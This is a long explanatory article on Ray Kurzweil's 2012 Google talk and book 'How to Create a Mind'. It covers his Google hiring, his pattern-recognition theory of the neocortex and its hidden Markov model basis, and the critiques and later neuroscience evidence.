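# Ray Kurzweil's 2012 Talk at Google on "How to Create a Mind"

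## When did Kurzweil give the talk, and what was his connection with Google?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave the talk *How to Create a Mind* at Google in 2012. It lasts about 79 minutes, and Google published the video that November, while Kurzweil was promoting a book of the same title. The book's thesis is that the thinking part of the human brain works by repeating one method many times, and that engineers can copy this method in software. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029.

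Kurzweil spoke as a visiting author and was not yet a Google employee. He started there as a director of engineering on December 17, 2012, more than three weeks after the video went online.

Kurzweil's subject is the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, where he locates thinking. In an interview with himself on the *About The Author* page of the book's website, he describes it as a sheet about as thick as a dozen pieces of paper that makes up 80 percent of the human brain's mass. In his theory, each of its roughly 300 million small modules recognizes a pattern. He describes the whole project as an effort to "reverse-engineer" the brain, which means understanding its methods and then recreating them in a computer with enough capacity.

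Kurzweil relies on the Turing test to judge whether the copy has worked. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and a machine passes if judges who converse with it in text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil treats the test as a measure of consciousness as well as intelligence, which is a much larger claim. His standard for human-level AI is also demanding, since machines must match human intelligence in every respect in which people were still superior in 2012. Chess does not count toward this standard because a computer had already beaten the world champion in 1997.

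The Singularity is a separate and later event, the merger of human and machine intelligence, which Kurzweil imagines as a gradual process and expects around 2045. In the self-interview he describes devices the size of blood cells that would enter the brain in the 2030s and connect its neurons wirelessly to computers on the internet. A person could then use billions of pattern recognizers, compared with the brain's natural 300 million. A decade later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he said that by 2045 people would be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold".

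### Kurzweil's work before 2012

Kurzweil was 64 when he gave the talk, and he was already known for machines that read print aloud and recognize speech. The description of Talks at Google's video *How to Create a Mind* credits him as principal developer of the first "omni-font" character recognition (software that reads print in any typeface), the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people, and the first commercially marketed large-vocabulary speech recognition. The singer Stevie Wonder used the reading machine.

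These inventions are directly relevant to the book. A program that reads print has to recognize a capital A in hundreds of shapes, some smudged or broken, and Kurzweil uses the crossbar of a capital A as an example of a simple pattern that a module in the neocortex might recognize. Speech is harder because the same word sounds different from each speaker. Kurzweil's speech systems of the 1980s and 1990s learned from many thousands of hours of recordings, which they could process in an hour or two. He says he helped pioneer one of the statistical methods for such problems, the hierarchical hidden Markov model, which infers unseen causes such as words from uncertain signals such as sounds. By 2012 he believed that the mathematics of the neocortex was very similar.

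In the statement announcing his job at Google, reprinted in 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012), Kurzweil traced his interest in machines that learn to the age of fourteen, when he designed software that wrote original music. He also had a reason beyond engineering for copying the brain. He told Ingrid Wickelgren, who interviewed him for television and wrote about it in Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, that understanding the brain better would make it easier to fix problems with it.

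Most of the public knew Kurzweil for his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that humans and machines would merge. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. *How to Create a Mind* added a specific account of what the machines would have to copy, which the earlier book had needed. He had been working on the new book since at least 2009, when he told the audience at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, about a book in progress called *How the Mind Works and How To Build One* (The New Atlantis, 2009). He had also spoken at Google before, in July 2009.

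### The recording

Boris Debic hosted the talk for Authors at Google, which was then the name for book talks in the series Google now calls Talks at Google. The video runs for 1 hour, 19 minutes and 4 seconds. Talks at Google released the talk again as a podcast episode on December 2, 2022, with a note that it had first come out in November 2012. The episode is about two minutes longer than the video, presumably because of a spoken introduction.

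The official description covers how the brain functions, how the mind emerges from it, emotional and moral intelligence, the origins of consciousness, what would follow if people vastly increased their intelligence, and the prospect of merging with intelligent technology. But this text appears under the heading "About the book", followed by endorsements from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, and other admirers. It is good evidence for the book's contents but weaker evidence for what Kurzweil said on stage, since he may have left much of the book out of a 79-minute talk.

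The programmer Mark Watson, who watched the talk, recalled in *Ray Kurzweil On Future AI Project At Google* that Kurzweil had discussed Watson, the IBM computer (no relation) that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Kurzweil was interested in how the computer extracts meaning from the articles it reads. People get more out of any single article, but the computer can read every article in Wikipedia, which no person can do. Mark Watson was writing about both the Google talk and a separate 11-minute interview. It is clear enough that Kurzweil brought up the IBM computer at Google, but the comparison with human readers may come from either source.

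He made the same point at more length in the self-interview. He conceded that Watson understood a page of text substantially less well than a person does, but said it won because it had read 200 million pages in a matter of weeks and remembered all of them. This is an argument about scale, which Kurzweil had also been discussing with Google's chief executive a few months earlier.

Kurzweil's December 14 interview on the radio program *Science Friday* is a close substitute for his spoken argument in those weeks, and the public radio station WFDD carries a transcript. He told the host, Ira Flatow, that the neocortex consists of one module repeated about 300 million times, and that each module can recognize its pattern even when part of the pattern is hidden.

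### From a draft of the book to a job

Kurzweil and Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, already knew each other well. They had worked together on special projects over several years, according to a Guardian profile by Carole Cadwalladr quoted in insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014). They had also been talking about what Google was doing in AI and what Kurzweil wanted to do.

Kurzweil and Page met in July 2012 to discuss the book, which Page had read in draft. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning* (2013), Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build a truly intelligent computer, one that could understand language and then draw inferences and make decisions on its own. He was looking for an investment from Page, according to the Benton Institute's *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief*. Kurzweil himself recalled, less specifically, that he was interested in doing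 a project or maybe starting a company.

Page objected on practical grounds, since both men thought that stronger AI would need data and computing power on Google's scale, which a start-up does not have. "I could try to give you some access to it," Page told him, but he thought this would be very difficult to arrange for an independent company, so he suggested that Kurzweil do the work inside Google. According to Cadwalladr's profile, the offer also let Kurzweil keep the independence he had enjoyed in his own firms while gaining Google's resources. That assurance was probably important to Kurzweil, who had never held a job outside his own companies, and he decided quickly.

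Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) came out four months later, on November 13, in the middle of a long publicity tour. He had spoken at the Demo technology conference in early October and at another conference, Techonomy, near Tucson the day before publication. Radio and television interviews followed. The Google talk was part of this tour. Its exact day is uncertain, but a blogger had embedded the video by Thursday, November 22, in a post titled *Ray Kurzweil "How to Create a Mind", Authors at Google* (2012), which said Kurzweil had "recently" spoken there. On December 12, two days before the news of Kurzweil's job at Google, the blogger and interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *Authors at Google*, recommended the video simply as a good place to start with the new book.

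Kurzweil announced his Google job on Friday, December 14, and Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* reported it the same day. His statement, as 9to5Google reprinted it, included his title and his starting date, Monday, December 17. He also defended his record, writing that in 1999 critics had called him unrealistic for predicting that self-driving cars and phones that answer questions would arrive within about a decade, and that Google had since demonstrated the cars.

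Later accounts blur this order of events. A February 2013 Globe and Mail article, excerpted in the press section of the book's website (also headed *About The Author*), presented the job as a reward that arrived as soon as the book came out. Page had made his suggestion in July, when the book was still a draft. The article also credits Google with the announcement, but Geoff Duncan of Digital Trends reported in December that the news came from Kurzweil's own site, which he took as a possible sign that Kurzweil would keep some independence. Duncan's version is the better one because he was writing within days of the event and AFP also traced the news to Kurzweil's newsletter. *Deep learning* gives January as Kurzweil's start date, while Kurzweil himself gave December 17. The December reports all rely on a statement he made before his first day, so he could conceivably have begun work after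 the holidays.

Kurzweil had known of Page's suggestion for about four months when the video appeared, but none of these accounts includes the date he accepted it. He may already have accepted, at least privately, when he spoke to Google's staff. He was a visiting author, but he had an unusually close connection to Page, who ran the company.

### What Google hired him to do

The December 14 statement mentioned new projects in machine learning and language processing but gave no details. By 2014, Kurzweil's one-line mission statement was to help bring natural language understanding to Google. "Natural language" means the languages people speak and write, as opposed to programming languages.

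This seems narrower than the start-up he had described to Page, whose purpose was to reverse-engineer the brain. But Kurzweil probably did not see it as a retreat, because a computer that understood language was the first thing he had wanted the company to build, and the Turing test, his measure of success, is a test of conversation. Google also had a use for the result. In the self-interview, he predicted that within three to five years search engines would work from an understanding of what each page says, rather than largely matching keywords as they did in 2012, and that other systems would listen to their users' conversations and answer questions before anyone asked them.

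Google's research director, Peter Norvig, welcomed Kurzweil in a comment to AFP (*Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google*, 2012). Norvig praised his "ambitious, long-term thinking" and expected his approach to problems to help projects already under way. Outsiders were less sure about the appointment, and Duncan asked whether Kurzweil would be a figurehead or a driving force.

The terms suggest that Kurzweil planned to take an active role at Google. He had spent much of the previous forty years working from a lab in Boston, but he told reporters that the new job was full time at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, though he would keep lecturing and writing books. He called the job the culmination of "literally 50 years" of attention to artificial intelligence. He stayed for many years, and his publisher's biography for *How to Create a Mind* gives a later title, Principal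 Researcher and AI Visionary.

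## How does Kurzweil think the neocortex works, and how would a machine copy it?

Kurzweil thinks the neocortex uses one method for nearly everything, from seeing edges to getting a joke. He calls this the pattern recognition theory of mind. The method is to recognize an arrangement of parts, treat the arrangement as a single symbol, and use that symbol as part of a larger arrangement. For example, strokes make letters, letters make words, and words make ideas. Kurzweil thinks only mammals can do this, because only mammals have a neocortex.

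Kurzweil thinks the brain's design is fairly simple, even though the brain looks complicated. In the *Introduction* to *How to Create a Mind*, he compares it to a forest. Someone who describes every branch of every tree will conclude that a forest is unimaginably complex, yet the concept of a forest is simpler than the concept of a tree. Similarly, he writes, a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex. He also points to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image that a computer draws by repeatedly applying one short formula, z² + c. Kurzweil locates the brain's equivalent of that formula in the genome, which he estimates at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression.

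### One module, repeated 300 million times

Kurzweil told Fortune's Brian O'Keefe in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) that the repeated unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons. The 300 million modules contain about 30 billion neurons in total. Each module learns one pattern and from then on signals the probability that the pattern is present.

Kurzweil's descriptions of how a module learns differ somewhat. On NPR he said that the wiring inside a module never changes and that learning alters only the connections between modules. But the book's introduction says that ideas and skills reside in connections both within and between modules, and the review on Fourmilab interprets the book as saying that training adjusts the strengths of connections inside each module. An engineer would need to know which version is right, because if the wiring inside is fixed, a module can learn its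 pattern only through changes in which other modules feed it.

When a person reads, modules at the bottom of the hierarchy respond to strokes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. They send signals to modules for whole letters, which send signals to modules for words. Other modules recognize the spoken word "apple." Further up, modules combine the senses, and can recognize from a certain fabric, voice and perfume that Kurzweil's wife has entered the room. Modules at the top recognize irony, beauty and humor.

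Kurzweil's counts of the levels are loose illustrations that he did not measure. In a 2014 TED talk, transcribed as *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking (Full Transcript)*, he put recognizing his wife's arrival five levels above recognizing the word "apple", and irony ten levels above that. On the radio in 2012, he put her arrival ten levels above the word.

He is more definite that the modules at the top are no more sophisticated than the ones at the bottom. A module for irony works just like a module for a crossbar, but the two have different hierarchies beneath them. To support this, he describes a 16-year-old girl who was awake during brain surgery and laughed whenever the surgeons stimulated a particular spot. They first thought they had triggered a reflex, but she was finding things funny, including the surgeons standing there. Kurzweil concludes that they had found one of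 the places that represent humor. The case is good evidence that activity at one spot can make a person amused, but it doesn't show much about how the cells there do it.

Modules pass evidence about what is on the page up the hierarchy, and they also send expectations about what should be there back down. Once a reader has seen A-P-P-L, the module for "apple" sends a signal to the modules for E that lowers their thresholds, so a sloppy mark that would not normally count as an E is now good enough.

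Kurzweil thinks people build this hierarchy from experience, about one level at a time, rather than being born with it. He told NPR that his one-year-old grandson had already laid down several levels. Many modules are duplicates at first, with thousands recognizing the same crossbar. By about age 20, a person has filled all 300 million modules. Learning something new then requires giving up some of the duplicates, which Kurzweil calls the art of forgetting.

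### Why Kurzweil believes it

Kurzweil begins the book's case with thought experiments. In one, he asks readers to recite the alphabet forwards and then backwards. Most people find the second much harder, although they know all the letters and their order. A computer that stored the alphabet as a list could read it equally well in either direction. Kurzweil infers that the brain stores memories as sequences that run one way.

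Another experiment is to picture someone you have met only once or twice. The image is usually vague, which Kurzweil takes as a sign that the brain stores patterns of features rather than photographs or recordings. In his theory, remembering someone means activating the same patterns used to recognize them. Both experiments fit this theory, but they would also fit a simpler one, since a chain of one-way links with no hierarchy would make the alphabet just as hard to recite backward.

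The anatomical argument is more important, because the theory depends on the neocortex being much the same everywhere. Neuroscientists have traditionally emphasized specialized regions. For example, the fusiform gyrus responds to faces, and region V1, which receives signals from the eyes, detects simple features such as edges. Kurzweil argues that these regions all run the same algorithm and have different jobs because they receive different inputs.

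His most striking evidence is that in people born blind, V1 helps to process high-level concepts in language, which he describes as the opposite end of the scale from edges. This would be hard to explain if V1 were built only for vision. He also cites patients in whom one region takes over the work of another after an injury. Research that was new when he was finishing the book also found a regular grid of connections in the neocortex. Researchers still dispute how uniform the neocortex is.

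Kurzweil also uses the neocortex's uniformity to explain what makes humans different from other mammals. He thinks a larger forehead made room for more neocortex, and that the increase was the main thing that made language, art and science possible. If he is right, a machine with billions of modules might go as far beyond people as people went beyond other mammals.

### A worked example: the blurred letter

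A small calculation, using invented numbers rather than Kurzweil's, shows how evidence and expectation combine. Suppose a reader has seen the letters APPL and then a blurred mark. Judged by shape alone, the mark scores 0.6 for F and 0.4 for E. It looks nothing like a Y, which rules out "apply." At the word level, however, E is very likely after APPL (0.95), while F would require a misprint or a strange name (0.05).

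| Letter | Fit with the mark | Expected after APPL | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 93% |
| F | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 7% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the two, 0.41, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent. E is much more probable, although the mark itself looks more like an F.

This is also what lowering a threshold means. Without an expectation, the answer would be E only if the mark fitted E better than F. Here the word level makes E 19 times as likely as F, so the answer is E unless the mark fits F more than 19 times as well. Clear evidence can still outweigh the expectation. If the mark scored 0.99 for F and 0.01 for E, the answer would be F, with a probability of about 84 percent, and the reader would notice a misprint.

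### Hidden Markov models in layers

Kurzweil argues that engineers already had mathematics of this kind. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly, each of which produces something observable. In reading, the hidden states are the letters the writer intended, and the observations are the marks on the page. The model needs two main sets of numbers. Transition probabilities give the chance that one state follows another, and observation probabilities give the chance that a state produces a particular mark. The probability of a whole sequence of states $z$ together with the marks $x$ is then

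$$P(x,z) = P(z_1)\,P(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,P(x_t \mid z_t)$$

This applies the multiplication from the blurred-letter example to the whole line. The 0.95 corresponds to a transition probability and the 0.4 to an observation probability. A program compares the possible sequences and chooses the most probable one.

In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one, which is a problem for reading. If the current state is just the letter L, the model can predict the next letter only from how often each letter follows L in English, which doesn't justify giving E a probability of 0.95. A hierarchical model solves this problem by allowing a state to contain a whole smaller model. The word-level state "apple" runs through A, P, P, L and E at the letter level and then returns to the word level, where "apple" might lead to "pie". The L in "apple" is now a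 different state from the L in "cold", and E almost always follows it. Each letter could in turn contain a model of its strokes.

Fine, Singer and Tishby (1998) introduced and named this type of model in *The Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model*, with language, handwriting and speech in mind. They also showed how it could learn from unlabeled data. The program starts with guessed probabilities, works out which hidden states probably produced the data, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats. When they applied the model to text, its levels came to correspond to structures of different lengths. In joined-up handwriting, it found repeated strokes that stood for combinations of letters. The original method was too slow for many uses, but Murphy and Paskin (2001) found a simpler one in *Linear-time inference in Hierarchical HMMs*, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of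 the sequence.

Kurzweil said in 2012 that he had helped pioneer the method "a couple of decades ago", but its name dates from 1998. He was probably using the name broadly, to include earlier speech recognizers that built models of words out of models of sounds. His own systems are good evidence that such models can recognize speech, but they don't show whether neurons do anything similar.

### The recipe for a digital mind

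One way to copy a brain in software is to simulate its cells in detail, as Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project was trying to do, with a full brain planned for 2023. Kurzweil thought the project was valuable, but that a simulation of every molecule would run too slowly to learn anything. He preferred to copy what the neocortex does and leave out most of the biology. He compared this with aviation, which enormously amplified a subtle effect of air moving over a curved surface.

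Kurzweil's digital neocortex would begin as a set of pattern recognizers that organize themselves into a hierarchy, using hierarchical hidden Markov models. He would let a genetic algorithm choose the many design settings, such as how much duplication to allow. A genetic algorithm creates many versions of a design, tests them, keeps the best, mixes their settings with some random changes, and repeats this over many generations. He had used the technique in his speech recognition work. He was much less impressed by neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units.

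The next step is education, which Kurzweil describes in *How to Make a Mind* (2013), a magazine extract from the book. A hierarchy can learn only one or two levels at a time, so he would start with networks that engineers had already trained to recognize speech, print and sentence structure. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly and gain a new level of concepts with each reading, much as people understand a book better the second time. It would have plenty to read, since the web had billions of pages and the English Wikipedia alone had about 4 million articles. One digital neocortex could also copy a skill to another in minutes or seconds.

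Kurzweil also wants to add parts that the human brain lacks. The main one is a critical-thinking module that would run constantly in the background and check whether the system's ideas contradict each other. He writes that people can calmly hold inconsistent beliefs because they lack such a module. When the module found a conflict, it would search its own knowledge and the published literature for a resolution. It might reject one of the ideas or find a more general idea that explains both. The extract doesn't explain how the module would detect a conflict, which seems like most of the difficulty.

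A similar module would collect the open questions in every field and look for answers in unrelated fields. Kurzweil's example is how evolution, which has no direction, could have produced greater intelligence. He finds a hint in the physics of gases, where molecules in a beaker move at random, yet almost all of them eventually leave it. The digital mind could also work through many lists at once, such as lists of the constraints on a solution. He says people can manage about four lists at once.

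For exact knowledge, Kurzweil would add something like Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from data its staff have checked by hand. Its creator, Stephen Wolfram, reported that it answered successfully about 90 percent of the time and estimated that self-organizing methods typically reached about 80 percent. Kurzweil warns that the two figures are hard to compare because people choose questions they expect each system to handle. He wants to use both methods, a combination that he says "essentially describes a human with a computer".

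Finally, the machine needs a goal. In people, the older parts of the brain supply drives such as pleasure and fear, and the neocortex redirects them, so a drive for conquest might lead someone to write a poem. A digital mind has no old brain, so its designers must choose its goals. A machine whose goal was to pass the Turing test would need an invented life story and would have to hide most of its knowledge. Kurzweil also suggests the goal of contributing to a better world, but he admits that this raises the question "better for whom?" He would begin the machine's moral education with the golden rule.

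The recipe includes little about a body, although many researchers think intelligence depends on having one. When Wickelgren raised this in the interview she described for Scientific American, Kurzweil acknowledged the limitation but replied that people can think about abstract concepts in a way removed from the body. He also saw an advantage in leaving the body out, since the machine would not feel aggression or jealousy.

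### Watson as evidence, and what AI still lacked

Watson, the IBM computer that won at *Jeopardy!*, was Kurzweil's favorite evidence that machines could already do some of this. Nobody had programmed its knowledge fact by fact, and it could handle clues with puns and metaphors. Critics objected that Watson only calculated statistics and did not truly understand anything. Kurzweil answered that the neocortex also works with probabilities, so if statistics do not count as understanding, people do not understand anything either. This answer assumes his theory of the neocortex is right, which Watson's victory could not establish. Watson is also an awkward model for the theory, because Kurzweil described it as having hundreds of interacting subsystems, which does not sound like one module repeated many times.

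Watson is better evidence for Kurzweil's narrower point that wide reading can compensate for weak reading. He later gave figures for this in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*. After reading one page, Watson might put the chance that Barack Obama was president at 56 percent, while a person reading the same page would put it at 98 percent. If Watson started at even odds, about sixteen independent pages of that quality would bring it to 98 percent, by the same kind of multiplication as in the letter example. It would need more than sixteen real pages, because they often copy each other, but it had 200 million pages to draw on.

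*Jeopardy!* answers are short, and Kurzweil conceded that Watson, despite all the pages it had read, could not have worked out the main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* by reading the novel. At best, a modified version could have found documents in which other people discussed those themes.

In the self-interview on the website for How to Create a Mind, Kurzweil explained why AI in 2012 still fell short of people. The hardware was too weak, except for the largest supercomputers, which AI researchers generally did not use. Programs also could not build their own hierarchies as well as the brain does. Most hierarchical hidden Markov models had fairly fixed connections, so they could learn probabilities but could not add new levels of ideas as a child does. This gap is serious because the self-built hierarchy is central to his theory.

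The remaining problem was educating the machine, because even a perfect copy of the neocortex would do nothing useful at first, just as a newborn cannot hold a conversation. Kurzweil expected machines to learn much faster than children, but he thought they would eventually need experiences as sophisticated as those people learn from. In 2012, engineers did not yet know how to provide such experiences.

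## Does the evidence support Kurzweil's theory?

The evidence supports some of Kurzweil's theory. The neocortex looks fairly similar from place to place, and seeing and reading seem to work in levels. But neuroscientists have not found a module of 100 neurons that recognizes one pattern, and the AI that eventually mastered language used neural networks, which Kurzweil rated below hidden Markov models in 2012.

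### An old idea without a working model

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, criticized the book in The New Yorker soon after it came out, and Danaylov (2012) interviewed him about the article that December in *Gary Marcus on AI*. Marcus thought that only the theory's name was new. He traced the idea to the neocognitron, a visual pattern recognition program that the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980. He found an even closer match in hierarchical temporal memory, a theory promoted by Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer.

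The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layers. Cells in one layer detect a feature, such as a short line, at a particular spot. Cells in the next layer respond if that feature appears anywhere nearby, so the program can still recognize a handwritten digit that has shifted or stretched a little. Repeating these two layers several times lets the program build up from lines to whole digits. In the original version, signals traveled only upward, so it had no equivalent of Kurzweil's "apple" module, which sends a signal down that makes an E easier to recognize. In Hawkins's theory, signals do travel down. Each region of the neocortex learns sequences, predicts what will come next and sends its predictions to the regions below it.

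Marcus was right about this. Kurzweil had acknowledged the resemblance to Hawkins's work in the book, though he thought hierarchical hidden Markov models were better at detecting patterns. First Things' *Kurzweil’s Phantasms* likewise found most of the book's views more mainstream than Kurzweil's earlier predictions. The lack of novelty counts more against the book's subtitle, "The Secret of Human Thought Revealed", than against the theory.

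Marcus also complained that Kurzweil ignored psychology, which is a strange omission because psychologists had better evidence for the reading example than Kurzweil's thought experiments. In 1969 Gerald Reicher briefly flashed either a word or a single letter and asked people which of two letters had appeared in a given position. After the word WORK, for instance, the choice might be between K and D. Both make a word, so knowing English would not help anyone guess. People still did better when the letter had appeared in a word than when it had appeared alone. In 1981, three decades before Kurzweil's book, James McClelland and David Rumelhart reproduced the effect in a computer model that roughly matches his account of reading. The model had levels for strokes, letters and words, and the word level sent support back down to the letters.

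But reading short words is much simpler than recognizing irony, and Marcus wanted a working model of the whole theory. He noted that programmers had already built many similar machines, which had often performed poorly. Kurzweil came closest to answering him in The Futurist (2013), where he pointed out that carmakers were installing a system that warns drivers of danger, based partly on a model of the brain's visual processing by Tomaso Poggio of MIT. The system is a success for the hierarchical approach, but only in vision.

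A better answer came from a major image recognition contest held in 2012, just before the book's publication. Graduate students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto easily won it with deep learning (Ford, 2018, *Architects of Intelligence*). The correct label was missing from their program's top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The program was closely related to the neocognitron, so Marcus's point about poor performance was already becoming outdated. But it was also a neural network, which makes it awkward evidence for Kurzweil.

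Nobody could have built Kurzweil's own version from the book. A few months after publication he told an interviewer that he had left out his ideas about how to build the hierarchy because they were proprietary.

### Can recognition explain moods, decisions and reasoning?

The philosopher Colin McGinn, then at the University of Miami, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in March 2013. In the part that Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints, he remarks that the theory echoes Kurzweil's career as an inventor of machines that recognize words. His main objection is that recognition is part of perception, and most of mental life is not perception. A person who sees an apple recognizes it, but a person who has an itch, is in a bad mood or decides to get up doesn't obviously recognize anything. He says the same of imagination and reasoning.

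Kurzweil does not seem to have answered McGinn directly. Two months before the review, he had told O'Keefe that emotion was an important part of intelligence and that people still surpassed computers in emotional intelligence. But this doesn't explain how recognizing patterns could produce a feeling. He also attributed basic drives to older parts of the brain, so even if his theory is right, it covers the neocortex rather than the whole mind.

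He had a better answer about reasoning. He told Ford that a neural network can make a judgment with such high confidence that it appears to follow a strict rule, and can still handle rare exceptions, but that a system of hand-written rules can't match a neural network's flexibility. His example was Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense as logical rules, which he thought had become so complex that fixing one thing broke three others. Neural networks have since learned to write working programs and long mathematical arguments, so Kurzweil was probably right on this point.

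McGinn also objected to Kurzweil's writing that neurons "see" patterns and "shout" about them. He considered this a fallacy because it explains a person's ability to recognize things by putting smaller recognizers inside the head. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert said he found McGinn's review devastating in general but insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognize things, even if nobody yet knows how. McGinn replied that neurons only enable a person to recognize things, as wings enable a bird to fly.

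The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know what a mind is, and philosophers had written about it at length. *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"*, a review in Prospect, complained that Kurzweil seemed only dimly aware of the criticism of his central assumption, that the mind is a kind of computer. The disagreement matters much less to an engineer, because a machine can use the output of a circuit that responds only to E whether or not "recognize" is the right word.

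### Can a machine learn about the world by reading?

MIT Technology Review asked another researcher, Boris Katz of MIT, about Kurzweil's plans at Google. Katz had spent decades trying to get machines to parse language, according to EEJournal's *What makes a mind?*. He objected that human intelligence depends on a lifetime of experiencing the world, which processing raw information can't replace, according to a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail* (moon_unit2, 2013).

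Kurzweil partly agreed. In 2018 he told Ford that computers still lacked real-world knowledge, and described one that had failed a reading test for eight-year-olds. The computer did not understand that a boy with muddy shoes had probably been walking in mud, or that his mother would be angry if he tracked mud onto the kitchen floor. But Kurzweil thought a machine could gain such knowledge by reading, once it could follow all the implications of what it read.

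Language models made progress even though this sounds circular, since the computer needed to know about mud to understand the story in the first place. They started with crude guesses about text, and as the guesses improved, the models could learn more from each new page. Today's models can understand the story about the muddy shoes, although they learned mostly from text and images and have no experience of cleaning floors. Katz's objection has held up better for physical skills, where reading about a task is a poor substitute for practicing it.

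### Does the whole neocortex run one algorithm?

Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist who reviewed the book for The Washington Post in January 2013, argued that Kurzweil's ideas were not a theory because nobody could test them. As an example, he cited Kurzweil's inference from recovery after brain injuries that the brain runs a single algorithm on small modules. Garfinkel reported that many of Kurzweil's detractors found this too big a jump and expected the brain to have many more algorithms. Yet he also wrote that the next three decades would show who was right, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the ideas can't be tested.

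Parts of the theory can be tested. If every region runs the same algorithm, for example, a region that receives a different kind of input should learn a different job. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. They reported in 2000 that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells also formed a map of the angles, although it was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex. This is strong evidence that input shapes a region's job, but weaker evidence that regions start out identical.

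The evidence from neuron counts is also mixed. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the cells in narrow strips through the full depth of the neocortex in several species. They found about 110 neurons per strip almost everywhere, which is close to Kurzweil's 100. But the primary visual cortex of primates had about two and a half times as many, and in 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons beneath a given area of surface varied about threefold between primate species. The strips also had no boundaries around them, and their width was chosen only because it was convenient for counting.

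Kurzweil's total of 30 billion neurons seems too high. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted cell nuclei in the brains of four men and found about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, enough for only 160 million of his modules. The theory could easily accommodate this correction, since little in it depends on the exact number.

Regions also differ in their cells. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad et al., 2023) measured gene activity in cells from eight regions of the human neocortex. All eight had the same 24 broad cell types, but in different proportions, and the primary visual cortex had some specialized cells of its own. A common algorithm with local adjustments would fit these results. Kurzweil had moved toward this view by 2018. When Ford pointed out that babies can recognize faces, Kurzweil answered that the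 fusiform gyrus has specialized circuitry that computes about a dozen simple features, such as the distance between the eyes, and feeds them into the hierarchy.

#### The disputed grid

In the book, Kurzweil cited a grid of connections reported by Van Wedeen and colleagues in *The Geometric Structure of the Brain Fiber Pathways* (2012). They used a type of MRI that detects the direction in which water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibers than across them, so a computer can reconstruct the fibers' paths. In humans and four other primate species, the team found sheets of parallel fibers that crossed at right angles, like woven cloth.

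Marco Catani and colleagues soon challenged the finding in the same journal, Science. They measured the angles of crossing fibers across the whole brain with a different analysis method and concluded that the grid was most likely an artifact of Wedeen's technique. Wedeen's team stood by the result, replying that its scans had three times the resolution of those in the comparison.

Even if Wedeen is right, the grid would be weak evidence for Kurzweil's theory. The scans show long bundles of fibers connecting distant regions, but they cannot show how a hundred neighboring neurons work together.

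#### A cubic millimeter of mouse brain

Researchers can now examine the brain's wiring at the scale Kurzweil's theory requires, at least in mice. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in Nature in April 2025, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. The team then cut a cubic millimeter of the same tissue into thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used AI to reconstruct the wiring. The reconstruction spans the primary visual cortex and several higher visual areas, and includes more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

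In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the data to find that neurons responding to similar features of the videos were connected more often than their physical closeness alone would predict. This was true within areas, between areas, and for connections that ran back down the hierarchy.

This is some of the best evidence yet for Kurzweil's general picture, because the same wiring rule applies at several levels and in both directions. But the rule is only a statistical tendency and does not divide the neurons into separate modules. The data also come from the visual cortex of one mouse. Regions that handle planning might follow the same rule, but this experiment could not show it.

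Hawkins still believes in a common algorithm, but he has moved away from the simple hierarchical view he once shared with Kurzweil. In *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025), Hawkins, Niels Leadholm and Viviane Clay note that many connections in the neocortex don't fit a strict hierarchy, and that regions on different levels sometimes respond at the same time. They propose that each cortical column, a small vertical section of the neocortex, learns models of complete objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. So a column in V1 could recognize a whole cup, whereas in Kurzweil's theory it would detect only edges.

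Their group has also built a program along these lines, called Monty, and tested it on simulated household objects. Monty is a working model of the kind Marcus asked for, though so far it recognizes objects and does not converse. It also makes Katz's point about experience more precise, because movement is essential to how Monty learns.

### Neural networks overtake hidden Markov models

Kurzweil had known about neural networks for longer than most of their supporters. He told Ford that in 1962, as a teenager, he went to Cornell to visit Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the perceptron. It read the printed letters Kurzweil brought perfectly if they were in the typeface Courier 10, but did worse with other typefaces. Rosenblatt said that feeding its output into a second perceptron, and then a third, would make it smarter, but by Kurzweil's account he died in 1971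 without trying it.

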